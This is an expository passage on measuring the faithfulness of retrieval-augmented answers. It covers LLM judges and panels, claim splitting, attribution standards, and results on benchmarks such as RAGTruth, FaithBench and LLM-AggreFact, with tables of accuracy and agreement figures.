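Using several judges multiplies the computation, and the effect on accuracy depends on how a program combines their verdicts. In their automatic FActScore, Min and colleagues tried accepting a fact only if two methods both accepted it. One method gave a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model the retrieved passages and asked whether the fact was true. The other masked each word of the fact in turn and measured the probability a second model assigned to that word.

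| Biographies written by | Human score | LLaMA judge alone | Both methods must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 56.6 | 41.1 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 75.4 | 58.7 |
| Perplexity AI | 71.5 | 71.6 | 61.6 |

The combination was far better for the two weaker systems and worse for the strongest. This can happen if, for example, two judges each wrongly accept 20% of unsupported claims and wrongly reject 5% of supported ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must accept a claim, only 4% of unsupported claims get through, but nearly 10% of supported ones fail. When half the claims are supported, one judge estimates 57.5% and the pair 47%, which is closer. When 90% are supported, one judge estimates 87.5% and the pair about 82%, which is further off, so a panel tuned on poor answers can underrate good ones.

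A judge's average score can also be close to the correct one when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. ChatGPT judged single facts more accurately than the LLaMA combination, but it overestimated the scores because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts. The LLaMA combination wrongly accepted some facts and wrongly rejected others, and these mistakes largely cancelled out in the average.

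Murugaraj and colleagues instead use a panel to measure stability. RAGVUE can repeat a check with different models and temperature settings (which control how random the output is) and report 1 minus the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 for the Opera House answer would give a stability score of 0.8. Murugaraj and colleagues suggest having a person review answers with low stability scores. That would catch disagreements between judges, but if three judges all missed the contradicted year, the answer would still get a 1.

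## Why it is hard to say whether a passage supports a claim

Every checking procedure requires a judge or an expert to decide whether a text supports a claim. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a simple test for this in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A claim $s$ is "attributable to identified sources", here a set of passages $P$, if a generic hearer would affirm "According to $P$, $s$" with a chosen level of confidence.

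The test applies to what a sentence means in its context. In one example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, "Wonderwall Music", and then how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". The claim to test is that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. Raters had to say whether they understood an answer before they saw the source, because people tend to forgive a vague answer when the source fills in what is missing. They then judged whether the source supported the answer, and failed the whole answer if any detail was unsupported.

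This definition doesn't specify who the generic hearer is or how confident that hearer has to be. The label for some claims depends on these two choices, though for many claims they make no difference.

### Strict and lenient support

Suppose a system that answers questions about medicines retrieves the sentence "Researchers have not studied the 40 mg dose in patients with kidney disease." It answers, "Patients with kidney disease should not take the 40 mg dose."

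On a strict reading, the passage does not support the answer's recommendation, because it only reports a gap in the research. Someone else could conclude from the same gap that these patients may take the dose under closer monitoring, and the passage gives no grounds for choosing between the two recommendations. Rashkin and colleagues told their raters to apply a similarly strict test, with no assumptions beyond the text. Murugaraj and colleagues also want to credit only claims with explicit support in the context. But the exact matching in their tool covers names and dates, and matching alone would not catch the problem here, because the answer has the right dose (40 mg) and the right patients.

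On a lenient reading, the answer is a fair interpretation of the passage. Drug information usually mentions an untested group as a warning, and the answer states what the warning means in practice. RAGAS leaves some room for this reading because it allows inference, and DeepEval's default rule should pass the answer because nothing in the passage contradicts it. Even Rashkin and colleagues let the users of their standard choose a threshold, on a spectrum of model outputs from near-verbatim extracts to synthesised information.

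The strict reading seems better for a faithfulness check, because "nobody has tested this" and "this is harmful" mean different things, and a physician would want to know which one is in the source. But a strict grader would also fail "The safety of the 40 mg dose in patients with kidney disease is unknown," which goes slightly beyond the passage, and few readers would want that. TREC offers its assessors a middle label for partial support, but graders would still have to agree on when to use it.

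The wording of the advice also matters, because the "according to" test does not apply to commands. It therefore excludes "Do not take 40 mg if you have kidney disease", although a patient would understand this just as they would the same advice worded as a statement.

### How much inference counts

Any workable rule has to allow some inference. The passage about Harrison gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album, November 1968, but not his age. Rashkin and colleagues still accept "25 years old" as attributable to it.

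They list a claim about the *Lord of the Rings* films as harder. The passage gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the rater also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the theatrical editions, which the passage specifies only for the first. Raters will disagree about whether the claim follows by arithmetic or depends on an assumption.

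Support is harder to judge when it depends on a longer chain of reasoning. Murugaraj and colleagues constructed the answer "No, even though there is no strong supporting evidence" to the question of whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. RAGAS gave the answer a faithfulness score of 1.0, and their own tool gave it 0. They attribute the score of 1.0 to RAGAS not combining several pieces of evidence. RAGAS may instead have dropped the "no" and extracted only the remark about missing evidence, which a judge could accept.

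### Qualifiers, numbers and scope

A passage might report that a drug reduced pain in adults with moderate arthritis, while the answer states that it reduces pain in arthritis. Nearly every word of the answer matches the passage, but the claim is much broader. Rashkin and colleagues told raters to fail answers that leave out important context or change even slight details. A judge has to notice the change before applying that rule, which is hard when the rest of the sentence matches.

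Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, studied cases where a system correctly labels a claim as supported but cites text that doesn't justify the label. In one, the cited text gave a different date from the claim. When Llama 3.1 8B checked claims against several retrieved documents, 67.4% of its labels were correct on one dataset, but only 29.7% of its "supports" verdicts cited text that entailed the claim, according to a separate model trained to detect entailment. The other 70% of these claims did not necessarily lack support, because some citations may have pointed to the wrong sentence when a better one was available.

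It is also hard to decide how much a wrong qualifier should lower a claim's score. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If this counts as one claim, a wrong year reduces its score to 0. TriQua counts the core statement and each of the two qualifiers as separate units, so the sentence would still get two thirds. That seems fair for a population figure, but it seems much less fair to give half credit to "Adults can take 40 mg, except those with kidney disease" if the exception in the source is for liver disease.

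Liu and colleagues compared TriQua's scores with human scores for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. The correlation was between 0.89 and 0.91 across five models, and the average error was about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. VeriScore, an older method that keeps qualifiers inside its claims, had an average error within 0.01 of TriQua's with every model. How a method treats qualifiers therefore made little difference to the score of a whole biography, although it can decide the label of a single claim.

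### Claims cut out of the answer

Making a claim stand alone requires enough detail to identify its subject, which is harder than replacing "it" with "the Sydney Opera House". *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim is shortened to "Ann Jansson won a medal", a passage about someone else with the same name could support it. Adding her date of birth and her club would identify her, but the passage would then have to confirm those details too. Gunjal and Durrett propose "molecular facts", which add just enough information to make the claim's meaning unique.

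One test used 726 claims from model-written biographies of people who share a name with someone else. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the claims, and a small trained checker compared each one with the Wikipedia pages about everyone with that name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page.

| Version of the claims | Average words | Correct, all claims | Correct, unsupported claims |
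|---|---|---|---|
| Original short claims | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Light rewriting (SAFE) | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Molecular facts | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% |
| Free rewriting | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% |

Free rewriting did best overall, but when Gunjal and Durrett examined a sample of 25 claims, they found unnecessary detail in 56% of its rewrites, compared with 24% for molecular facts. Even with molecular facts, the checker was wrong on about three in five unsupported claims, so names remained a serious problem.

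In a second experiment, Gunjal and Durrett measured the harm from too much context. They took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and generated articles that deliberately left out one detail. Unnecessary context turned a supported claim into an unsupported one in 1.7% of cases with the more careful rewriting prompt and 9.6% with the looser one.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) argue in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete. But if he was talking about electric vehicles, a checker who finds that he opposes healthcare regulation might wrongly refute the claim. A claim that halting the Florida recount secured Bush's presidency, however, can refer to "the court" without naming it.

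One study measured how often leaving context out of a claim changes the verdict on it. It used four methods to extract claims from 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot. GPT-4o then wrote the fullest possible version of each claim, and a program searched the web for evidence on both versions. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the method and the search engine. For another 7% to 10%, each version was supported by the evidence found for it, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. This can happen if "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies" becomes "an architect" and the search returns a man who designs buildings. The problem would probably affect a faithfulness check less, because it uses the same passages for both versions.

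Sometimes the answer itself is ambiguous. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies or one field at each. Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction method, Claimify, drops such a sentence if the surrounding text doesn't settle its meaning. That is better than guessing, but it removes some of the hardest sentences from the score.

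### Several passages at once

A judge that reads one document at a time can miss support that is split across documents, but one that reads them all together can accept a claim they don't support. Suppose one passage describes a 2019 trial in Leeds and another describes a trial with 400 patients. Each part of the claim "A 2019 trial in Leeds had 400 patients" appears in the context, but nothing shows that the passages describe the same trial. Dey and Collomosse call this patchwork support.

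Conflicting passages are harder, because the definition gives little guidance. If the search about the Sydney Opera House had found the correct year as well as the leaflet's misprint, a checker could accept either year, reject both, or require the answer to mention the conflict. *MiniCheck* needs support from only one document, so it would accept either year. Dey and Collomosse add a step that can overturn a "supports" verdict when another passage strongly contradicts the claim, which could reject both. Neither rule is wrong, but a judge following one would often disagree with an expert following the other.

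### Knowledge from outside the passage

Some passages are hard to understand without training. If a source advises against a drug at an eGFR below 30, a kidney specialist knows that this covers people with severe kidney disease, because eGFR estimates how well the kidneys filter blood. A general reader may not realize that the passage is about kidneys.

Rashkin and colleagues let their raters flag sources that required expert knowledge, and left flagged items out of the results. This was sensible for a first test of the standard, in which nine trained raters worked on news, Wikipedia tables and conversations. But it means we can learn little from their results about medical or legal sources, where a "generic hearer" may be the wrong person to ask.

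A rater's own knowledge can also lead them to see support that isn't there. One of the datasets includes a question about which musical contains "You'll Never Walk Alone". The human-written reference answer named *Carousel* and dated it to 1945, but the passage mentioned only the musical, not the year. A rater who knows the date can easily mark this answer as supported without noticing that the date is missing from the passage, and a language model that saw the date in training might do the same. Altering the evidence and checking whether the verdict changes can reveal this problem in a judge.

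Rashkin and colleagues consider some use of world knowledge unavoidable. Readers need it even to understand that "Mayer" in a passage about a charity is the singer John Mayer. It is hard to use that knowledge to understand a passage without also using it to supply facts the passage leaves out.

### How claim size changes the score

Splitting the same answer into finer claims can raise or lower its faithfulness score. If the context supports three of an answer's five claims, the score is 0.6. Splitting each supported claim in two raises the score to 0.75, because the context then supports six of eight claims. Splitting the two unsupported claims instead lowers it to 0.43, or three of seven.

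In general, if an answer scores $F$ and a finer method divides each supported claim into $a$ parts and each unsupported claim into $b$ parts, all of which keep their labels, the new score is

$$F' = \frac{aF}{aF + b(1-F)}$$

Splitting an answer into finer claims doesn't change its score if supported and unsupported claims break into the same number of pieces on average. The score rises if supported claims break into more pieces than unsupported ones. Splitting can also change the labels. If the context names Utzon as the designer of the Sydney Opera House but gives no date for the design, "Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House in 1937" is one unsupported claim. Split into the designer and the date, it becomes one supported and one unsupported claim.

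There is no natural point at which to stop splitting a sentence into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but also "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) calls how to split and verify "always underspecified". Different methods produce very different numbers of claims. Gunjal and Durrett cite averages from 20.2 to 32.9 per biography. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of those.

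The methods also differ in which details they include. On the Copilot answers, the most selective method, VeriScore, produced 7,420 claims, and the least selective, DnD, produced 27,717. VeriScore missed 44% of the verifiable details, while DnD included about 80% of the unverifiable ones, such as opinions. About 11% of DnD's claims did not follow from the answer they came from, compared with about 1% for VeriScore and Claimify. A system can therefore be penalised for something it never wrote, even if the judge labels the claim correctly.

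Claimify captured 88% of the checkable details and included 11% of the uncheckable ones, the best balance of the four methods. Metropolitansky and Larson designed both Claimify and the tests, and used GPT-4o for the extraction and most of the grading. They also checked samples by hand, and in one sample of 80 claims they disagreed with GPT-4o five times about whether a claim followed from its source.

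These differences affect agreement studies because researchers can compare a judge and an expert claim by claim only if both label the same list of claims. Their agreement then does not measure the quality of the list.

### Whether smaller claims are easier to judge

Splitting is supposed to make the judge's work easier. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested this in *Decomposition Dilemmas* with several splitting methods and checkers. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%. WiCE contains claims from Wikipedia, and FELM contains longer answers by ChatGPT.

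| Texts and checker | Unsplit | VeriScore | WiCE method | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| WiCE, MiniCheck (7B) | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| FELM, MiniCheck (7B) | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| FELM, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

FActScore's method, which produced the most claims, cost the stronger checker on each dataset 7 to 9 points. The weaker checkers usually gained a little. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Splitting pays off when

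$$A(k_d)(1-E) > A(k_o)(1-e_r)$$

where $A(k_d)$ is accuracy on the simpler claims, $A(k_o)$ is accuracy on the original text, $e_r$ is the error from one search for evidence, and $E$ is the combined error from splitting and from many searches. A strong checker already handles the original text well, so it has less to gain. They did not measure these error terms separately.

Longer texts benefit more from being split into claims. Hu and colleagues tested this on texts of up to nine sentences taken from Copilot answers. Splitting a single sentence into nine claims lowered the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.94 to 0.85. For nine-sentence texts, F1 rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

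Part of the damage came from searching separately for each claim, which a faithfulness check doesn't do. *MiniCheck* tested splitting with fixed documents, which is closer to RAG. Splitting each claim into two to four facts hardly changed GPT-4's performance, had mixed effects on trained checkers, and made checking two to four times as expensive.

An all-or-nothing rule, which passes an answer only if the judge accepts every claim, also makes the result depend on how many claims the answer is split into. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, independently of each other, an answer split into five supported claims passes 77% of the time, and the same answer split into ten passes 60% of the time. *DecMetrics* (2025) reports that performance fell slightly under such a rule, and attributes the drop to non-essential claims that are hard to verify.

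Splitting a claim into parts also has advantages. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how strong evidence for two parts of a claim can lead a checker to overlook a contradicted third part. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports similar errors, in which a model left a complex statement whole and accepted it on partial evidence. But the parts have to be relevant, and the evidence has to match them. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence. Repeating the same evidence for every part, which is roughly what RAGAS does, gave almost no gain on that dataset and lowered F1 by 0.07 on another. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made the checking of numerical claims worse, mainly because some sub-questions led the model to side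 issues.

Rigid splitting lowered accuracy the most in Dey and Collomosse's experiments, where a model divided each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how. On FEVER, a set of short claims about Wikipedia topics, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. Checking the extracted evidence again against the full claim raised it to 78.7%. Across the ten comparisons in which splitting had lowered accuracy, this second check recovered about half of the loss.

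### Judging errors and unsettled rules

A better judge could avoid many of these errors, for example by detecting a missing qualifier, adding three running times correctly, or distinguishing two people with the same name. Better splitting of answers into claims also helps. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o check FActScore's lists of claims for errors and used its comments to revise them, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on FELM rose from 57.9% to 67.0%.

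Two careful readers can understand every word of the passage in the kidney example and still apply different rules, so better reading ability would not settle it. It also would not settle how to treat conflicting passages, how much credit to give a half-right claim, or how much knowledge to expect of the reader. Specialist sources can be hard to understand as well as hard to set rules for. A judge may be unable to interpret the term eGFR, and even if it can, someone still has to decide whether it may use that knowledge.

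Rashkin and colleagues had to write rules of this kind for their raters, including when a surname is enough to identify a person, but the raters still disagreed on some items. One passage listed awards for "Veneman" without a first name, and three of five raters did not accept it as support for a claim about Ann Veneman. Two of the researchers also rated 50 items from each of two tasks and were generally stricter than the trained raters, mostly where the passage or the answer was vague. These two knew the standard well but were not specialists in the subjects, so their ratings are not evidence that professional knowledge makes people stricter.

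Metropolitansky and Larson's study suggests that discussing the rules can help raters agree. Three annotators labelled whether sentences contained a factual claim, and discussed their disagreements after two practice rounds. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final labelling, though practice may explain part of the rise. For the 40 mg dose, a rule could be that only a recommendation in the source can support a recommendation in the answer. Raters who accepted this rule would all fail the answer, even if they thought it was good advice.

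## Results on benchmarks with human labels

A benchmark with human labels contains source texts, answers or summaries that language models wrote from them, and labels from people who followed a set of rules to mark content that the source does not support. Anyone can score a judge by giving it the sources and answers without the labels, then comparing its judgments with the labels. Many benchmarks call all unsupported content "hallucination", even when it is true.

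The usual scores compare the judge's labels with human labels, which are taken as correct. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that match a human flag, recall is the share of human flags that the judge also raised, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unsupported and supported items. When errors are common, F1 for unsupported items alone can make a judge look better than it is. For example, if 60% of answers contain an error, a judge that flags every answer gets an F1 of 0.75, although its balanced accuracy is only 50%.

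Balanced accuracy, $B$, is easy to convert to kappa when half the items are unsupported:

$$\kappa = 2B - 1$$

When half the answers contain errors, a balanced accuracy of 80% corresponds to a kappa of 0.60. Kappa is lower when errors are rare, so a judge with the same balanced accuracy would get a lower kappa on a system that seldom makes mistakes than on a benchmark, where wrong answers tend to be common.

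### RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact and FaithBench

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 answers from six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models answered everyday questions using three retrieved passages each, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and bars from structured business data. The annotators came from a professional vendor and had degrees in English, communications or a related field. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported parts of each answer, and a third review followed if they differed considerably. The annotators classified each marked span as a conflict with the source or as baseless information, and as evident or subtle.

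One marked span concerns pregnancy scans. The passage recommends weeks 20 to 32 for good 3D pictures and says the best ones come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer recommended weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". The annotators called this an evident conflict, though someone reading quickly could easily miss it.

The annotators found unsupported content in 43.1% of the answers. The rate ranged from 29.1% for question answering to 68.6% for business descriptions. Two annotators agreed on whether an answer had any unsupported content in 91.8% of cases. If each flagged about 43% of answers, their kappa was about 0.83. Their agreement on the exact spans was lower, at 78.8%. The main result was that a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, trained on part of this data, detected unsupported content about as well as prompted GPT-4.

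LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark on which the *MiniCheck* checker matched GPT-4, merges 11 existing datasets, including RAGTruth. It covers summaries of news and meetings, answers from search engines, and claims from Wikipedia. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying the Verifiers* that it reduces all labels to two, so contradicted and unmentioned claims both count as unsupported. Combining datasets gives the benchmark breadth, but the annotators and their instructions differ between datasets, so the label for a borderline claim can depend on which one it came from.

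Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) designed *FaithBench* to contain only hard cases. They started from the summaries on Vectara's public leaderboard, where many models summarise the same passages, and ran five detectors on them: three trained checkers, plus GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as judges. They kept passages where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of ten summaries. After they removed noisy passages and some about sports their annotators didn't know well, 660 summaries of 66 passages remained.

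Eleven graduate students and machine learning engineers labelled them. Most specialised in detecting hallucinations, so they knew the task well but had no professional knowledge of the articles' subjects. They used four labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Consistent | The passage supports the summary. |
| Benign | The passage does not support something, but it is true or sensible and a reader would accept it. |
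| Questionable | People may differ on whether it is a hallucination. |
| Unwanted | The summary contradicts the passage or adds something that is neither supported nor true. |

In the first round, agreement between annotators was sometimes no better than chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0). The annotators then discussed their disagreements but did not have to resolve them. Afterwards, alpha was 0.75 for separating consistent summaries from unwanted ones, but 0.58 when questionable summaries were a third class and benign ones counted as consistent.

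GPT-4-Turbo did best of the 12 detectors, with a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 44.9%, which is worse than guessing. Low scores were likely because the summaries were chosen for dividing detectors. When five detectors split three to two on a summary, their average accuracy on it is 60% if the majority is right and 40% if it is wrong. But GPT-4-Turbo and three *MiniCheck* checkers were not used to choose the summaries, and they still scored only 50.5% to 57.7%. Summaries that divide some detectors are evidently hard for others too, though these scores don't show how well detectors do on ordinary summaries.

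*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared newer judges and checkers on FaithBench, on the RAGTruth summaries, and on parts of AggreFact and TofuEval, two collections that LLM-AggreFact also draws on. The table shows balanced accuracy for one verdict on each whole summary. Both LLM judges used the same prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning.

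| Method | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval meetings | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (0.1B) | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

On the three ordinary benchmarks, the LLM judges were correct about 80% of the time. These models are all well behind the best ones of late 2026, so current judges may do better.

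GPT-4o scored 56.3% on FaithBench in the original test and 62.5% in this one, with nearly the same prompt but different labels. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the most severe label that any annotator had assigned, and counted questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as consistent. Tamber and colleagues used the most severe label that a majority supported and left out the benign and questionable summaries. Their version of FaithBench was also slightly larger, with 750 summaries.

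Judging each claim separately did not reliably improve accuracy. With the RAGAS prompt, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on the RAGTruth summaries was 75.7%, about nine points lower than when it judged each summary as a whole. HHEM improved on FaithBench from 52.6% to 66.7% when it judged claims separately. But the benchmark's hard cases were chosen partly because HHEM's verdicts on whole summaries disagreed with those of other detectors. This probably lowered its whole-summary score and so explains part of the gain.

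### Partial support

All these scores were calculated with the labels reduced to two. Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation*, kept three grades. They used 12,681 pairs of a statement and a cited web page, which human assessors had labelled as full support (6,616 pairs), partial support (1,445) or no support (4,620). In one pair, the page supported the claim that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia, but not the detail that it lies in the Southern Ocean off Tasmania.

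The seven metrics tested were older automatic ones, and none was an LLM judge in the current sense. They were scored by ROC-AUC, the probability that a metric gives a randomly chosen item from the better-supported group a higher score than one from the other group, so guessing gets 50%. AutoAIS, a trained checker with 11 billion parameters, reached 92.7% when separating full support from no support, but 82.3% for full against partial and 74.2% for partial against none. BERTScore, which only measures how similar two texts are, did better than AutoAIS at separating partial support from none, with 79.9%.

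This suggests that a checker may look good on a benchmark with two labels because most of the items are clear cases. Many errors in RAG answers are like the Macquarie Island one, with one unsupported detail attached to a supported statement. The study is too old to show how well current LLM judges handle partial support.

### Giving the judge annotated answers to the same source

FaithJudge, introduced in the same paper by Tamber and colleagues, uses human labels both to guide the judge and to test it. To grade a summary, the judge receives other models' summaries of the same article, along with the spans that people marked in those summaries, the labels and the related parts of the article. Each FaithBench article has ten summaries, so the researchers could show the judge nine and have it grade the tenth.

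With examples, o3-mini's balanced accuracy on the consistent and unwanted summaries rose from 68.8%, the best result without examples, to 84.0%. GPT-4o's rose from 65.9% to 79.5%. The best trained checker reached 66.7%. The smallest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, didn't improve, so a judge apparently has to be fairly capable to benefit from the examples.

The judge flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries and 27 of 203 consistent ones, by the published counts, which gives a kappa of 0.64. The annotators agreed with each other slightly more on the same two labels, with an alpha of 0.75 after discussion. Including the benign and questionable summaries and counting them as unfaithful lowers the judge's kappa to 0.49. The judge passed 50 of the 84 benign summaries, even though their content went beyond the article.

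The gain was smaller on RAGTruth, which is less adversarial. Compared with a prompt without examples, the method raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy from 81.6% to 85.4% for answers to questions, from 80.3% to 84.9% for summaries, and from 75.1% to 85.1% for business descriptions.

The examples may have improved the judge's results by teaching it how the annotators distinguish an acceptable paraphrase from an unsupported addition. They may also have shown it which parts of the article are easy to get wrong. FaithBench includes passages that combine facts about two people in the same profession, and if several models mix them up, the annotated examples already show the mistake that the judge has to find. Adding more examples mainly helped the judge catch more of the unwanted summaries, with a small increase in false alarms, which fits either explanation.

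The method requires someone to have already labelled several answers to the same source before the judge can grade a new one. This is possible for a leaderboard, where every new model summarises the same fixed articles. But a RAG system in daily use retrieves a different set of passages for almost every question, so there are no labelled answers to show the judge.

General worked examples are much easier to obtain than examples about the same article. When Seo and colleagues gave models nine examples from outside their test set, o1's macro F1 rose from 85.4% to 88.7%. The two experiments used different data, but this gain is smaller than FaithJudge's, which suggests that much of FaithJudge's advantage on hard cases comes from examples about the same article.

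Vectara, which sells tools for detecting hallucinations, employed most of the researchers behind FaithJudge and has a commercial interest in the results. FaithJudge does report weaknesses in Vectara's own HHEM and some wrong labels in FaithBench. A test by an outside group on new articles would still be more convincing.

### Leaderboards and panels of judges

Vectara's original leaderboard asked each model to summarise a fixed set of articles, with a median length of about 217 words, and used HHEM to estimate how often the summaries were unfaithful. By 2025 the leaderboard covered more than 130 models. Vectara has since replaced the articles because they no longer separated the best models well.

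The order of the models is what matters on a leaderboard. Tamber and colleagues compared the FaithJudge and HHEM leaderboard rankings of the ten models in FaithBench with a ranking based on all three kinds of human annotation. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge ordered 6 differently from the human ranking, and the HHEM leaderboard ordered 16 differently. Ignoring ties, this gives a Kendall's tau of about 0.73 for FaithJudge and 0.29 for HHEM.

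The order also depends on what people count as a hallucination. In the original FaithBench results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest rate of unwanted content, but tied for seventh when questionable and benign additions also counted. When only unwanted content counts, the order in those results differs from Vectara's leaderboard for just 5 of the 45 pairs of models, giving a tau of 0.78. How well HHEM's ranking matches the human labels therefore depends on which labels are counted and which version of the benchmark is used.

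FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard from Google DeepMind for answers based on long documents, originally combined the verdicts of three judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to reduce the effect of any one judge favouring its own answers. Its developers compared several prompts for the judges, and Tamber and colleagues reused the one that had worked best for GPT-4o. With it, GPT-4o had an average balanced accuracy of 76.6% across the four benchmarks in the table.

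They also tested the idea behind the panel by having three models grade one another with FaithJudge. The table gives the number of answers, out of 511, that each judge flagged:

| Answers written by | o3-mini as judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | Llama 4 Maverick as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

No judge ranked itself above a model that both of the others preferred, and Gemini ranked o3-mini slightly ahead of itself. The judges differed far more in strictness. Gemini judged 6% of its own answers unfaithful, while Llama judged 14% of them unfaithful, so a published hallucination rate means little without the name of the judge.

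A majority vote of the three judges raised balanced accuracy on the RAGTruth summaries to 88.0%, from 84.9% for o3-mini alone. On the RAGTruth questions, it lowered balanced accuracy from 85.4% to 83.8%. Voting can correct an error that only one judge makes, but it can also overrule the best judge when that judge is right.

### Two judges and 1,600 summaries

Graded ratings allow a closer comparison with people. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (November 2026), Haldar, Cho and colleagues had two open models of about 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate the same 1,600 news summaries that Narayanan used. Crowd workers and experts with a background in summarization research had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including consistency with the article.

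Kendall's tau between the judge's consistency ratings and the median expert rating was 0.39 with Gemma as the judge and 0.38 with Qwen. These values measure agreement on individual summaries, not on the ranking of systems. Tau could not have reached 1 because the experts gave so many summaries the same rating, so the agreement is less weak than it looks.

The effect is easiest to calculate for fluency, where the median expert rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries. Two summaries chosen at random both have a 5 about 74% of the time, so at most 26% of pairs have different median ratings. The researchers used tau-b, which adjusts for ties, but the adjustment is incomplete if the judge's scores have hardly any ties. A judge that gave no tied scores and ordered all of those pairs correctly would reach a tau-b of only $\sqrt{0.26}$, or about 0.51. The experts' consistency ratings were also mostly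 very high, so the judges were probably closer to the maximum possible score than a tau of 0.39 suggests.

Krippendorff's alpha gives a better comparison with people, because Haldar and colleagues calculated it for the judges, the experts and the crowd:

| Compared with expert ratings of consistency | Alpha |
|---|---|
| One expert (average of three) | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.55 |
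| Median crowd worker rating | −0.35 |

The figure for one expert compares that expert with the median of the other two, and the other figures use the median of all three. On this measure, the two judges came much closer to the experts than the crowd did, but neither came as close as an expert.

Narayanan found almost no correlation between the same two panels, which suggests that their rankings of the summaries were unrelated rather than reversed. The crowd's alpha can still be negative because alpha also penalises a difference in level, and the crowd's most common rating was 4 on every criterion, while the experts tended to rate consistency higher. A judge could therefore agree with the experts more than this crowd did and still agree with them poorly. These experts also knew summarization rather than the subjects of the articles.

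Haldar and colleagues also tested whether the judges' internal activity contained information that their scores did not reflect. They trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' ratings from a few dozen features of a judge's internal activity, and tested it on 320 summaries. For consistency, alpha rose from 0.53 for Qwen's own scores to 0.69 for the classifier, but for Gemma it fell from 0.64 to 0.56. Some of Qwen's disagreement with the experts may therefore come from how it converts its internal activity into a score. However, the classifier had an advantage, because it was trained on the experts' ratings and the judge was not.

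### Errors in the labels

To find wrong labels, Seo and colleagues took a balanced sample of 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. Four LLMs checked every claim. When an LLM disagreed with the human label, the researchers used other prompts to check its reasoning for completeness, logic and faithfulness. The reasoning passed all three tests for only 344 claims, and two of the researchers reviewed each of these by hand.

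The original label was wrong for 117 of these claims (6.7% of the whole sample), and another 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. The model was wrong in 68 cases. So when a strong model produced a coherent argument against a label, the label was wrong more often than the model.

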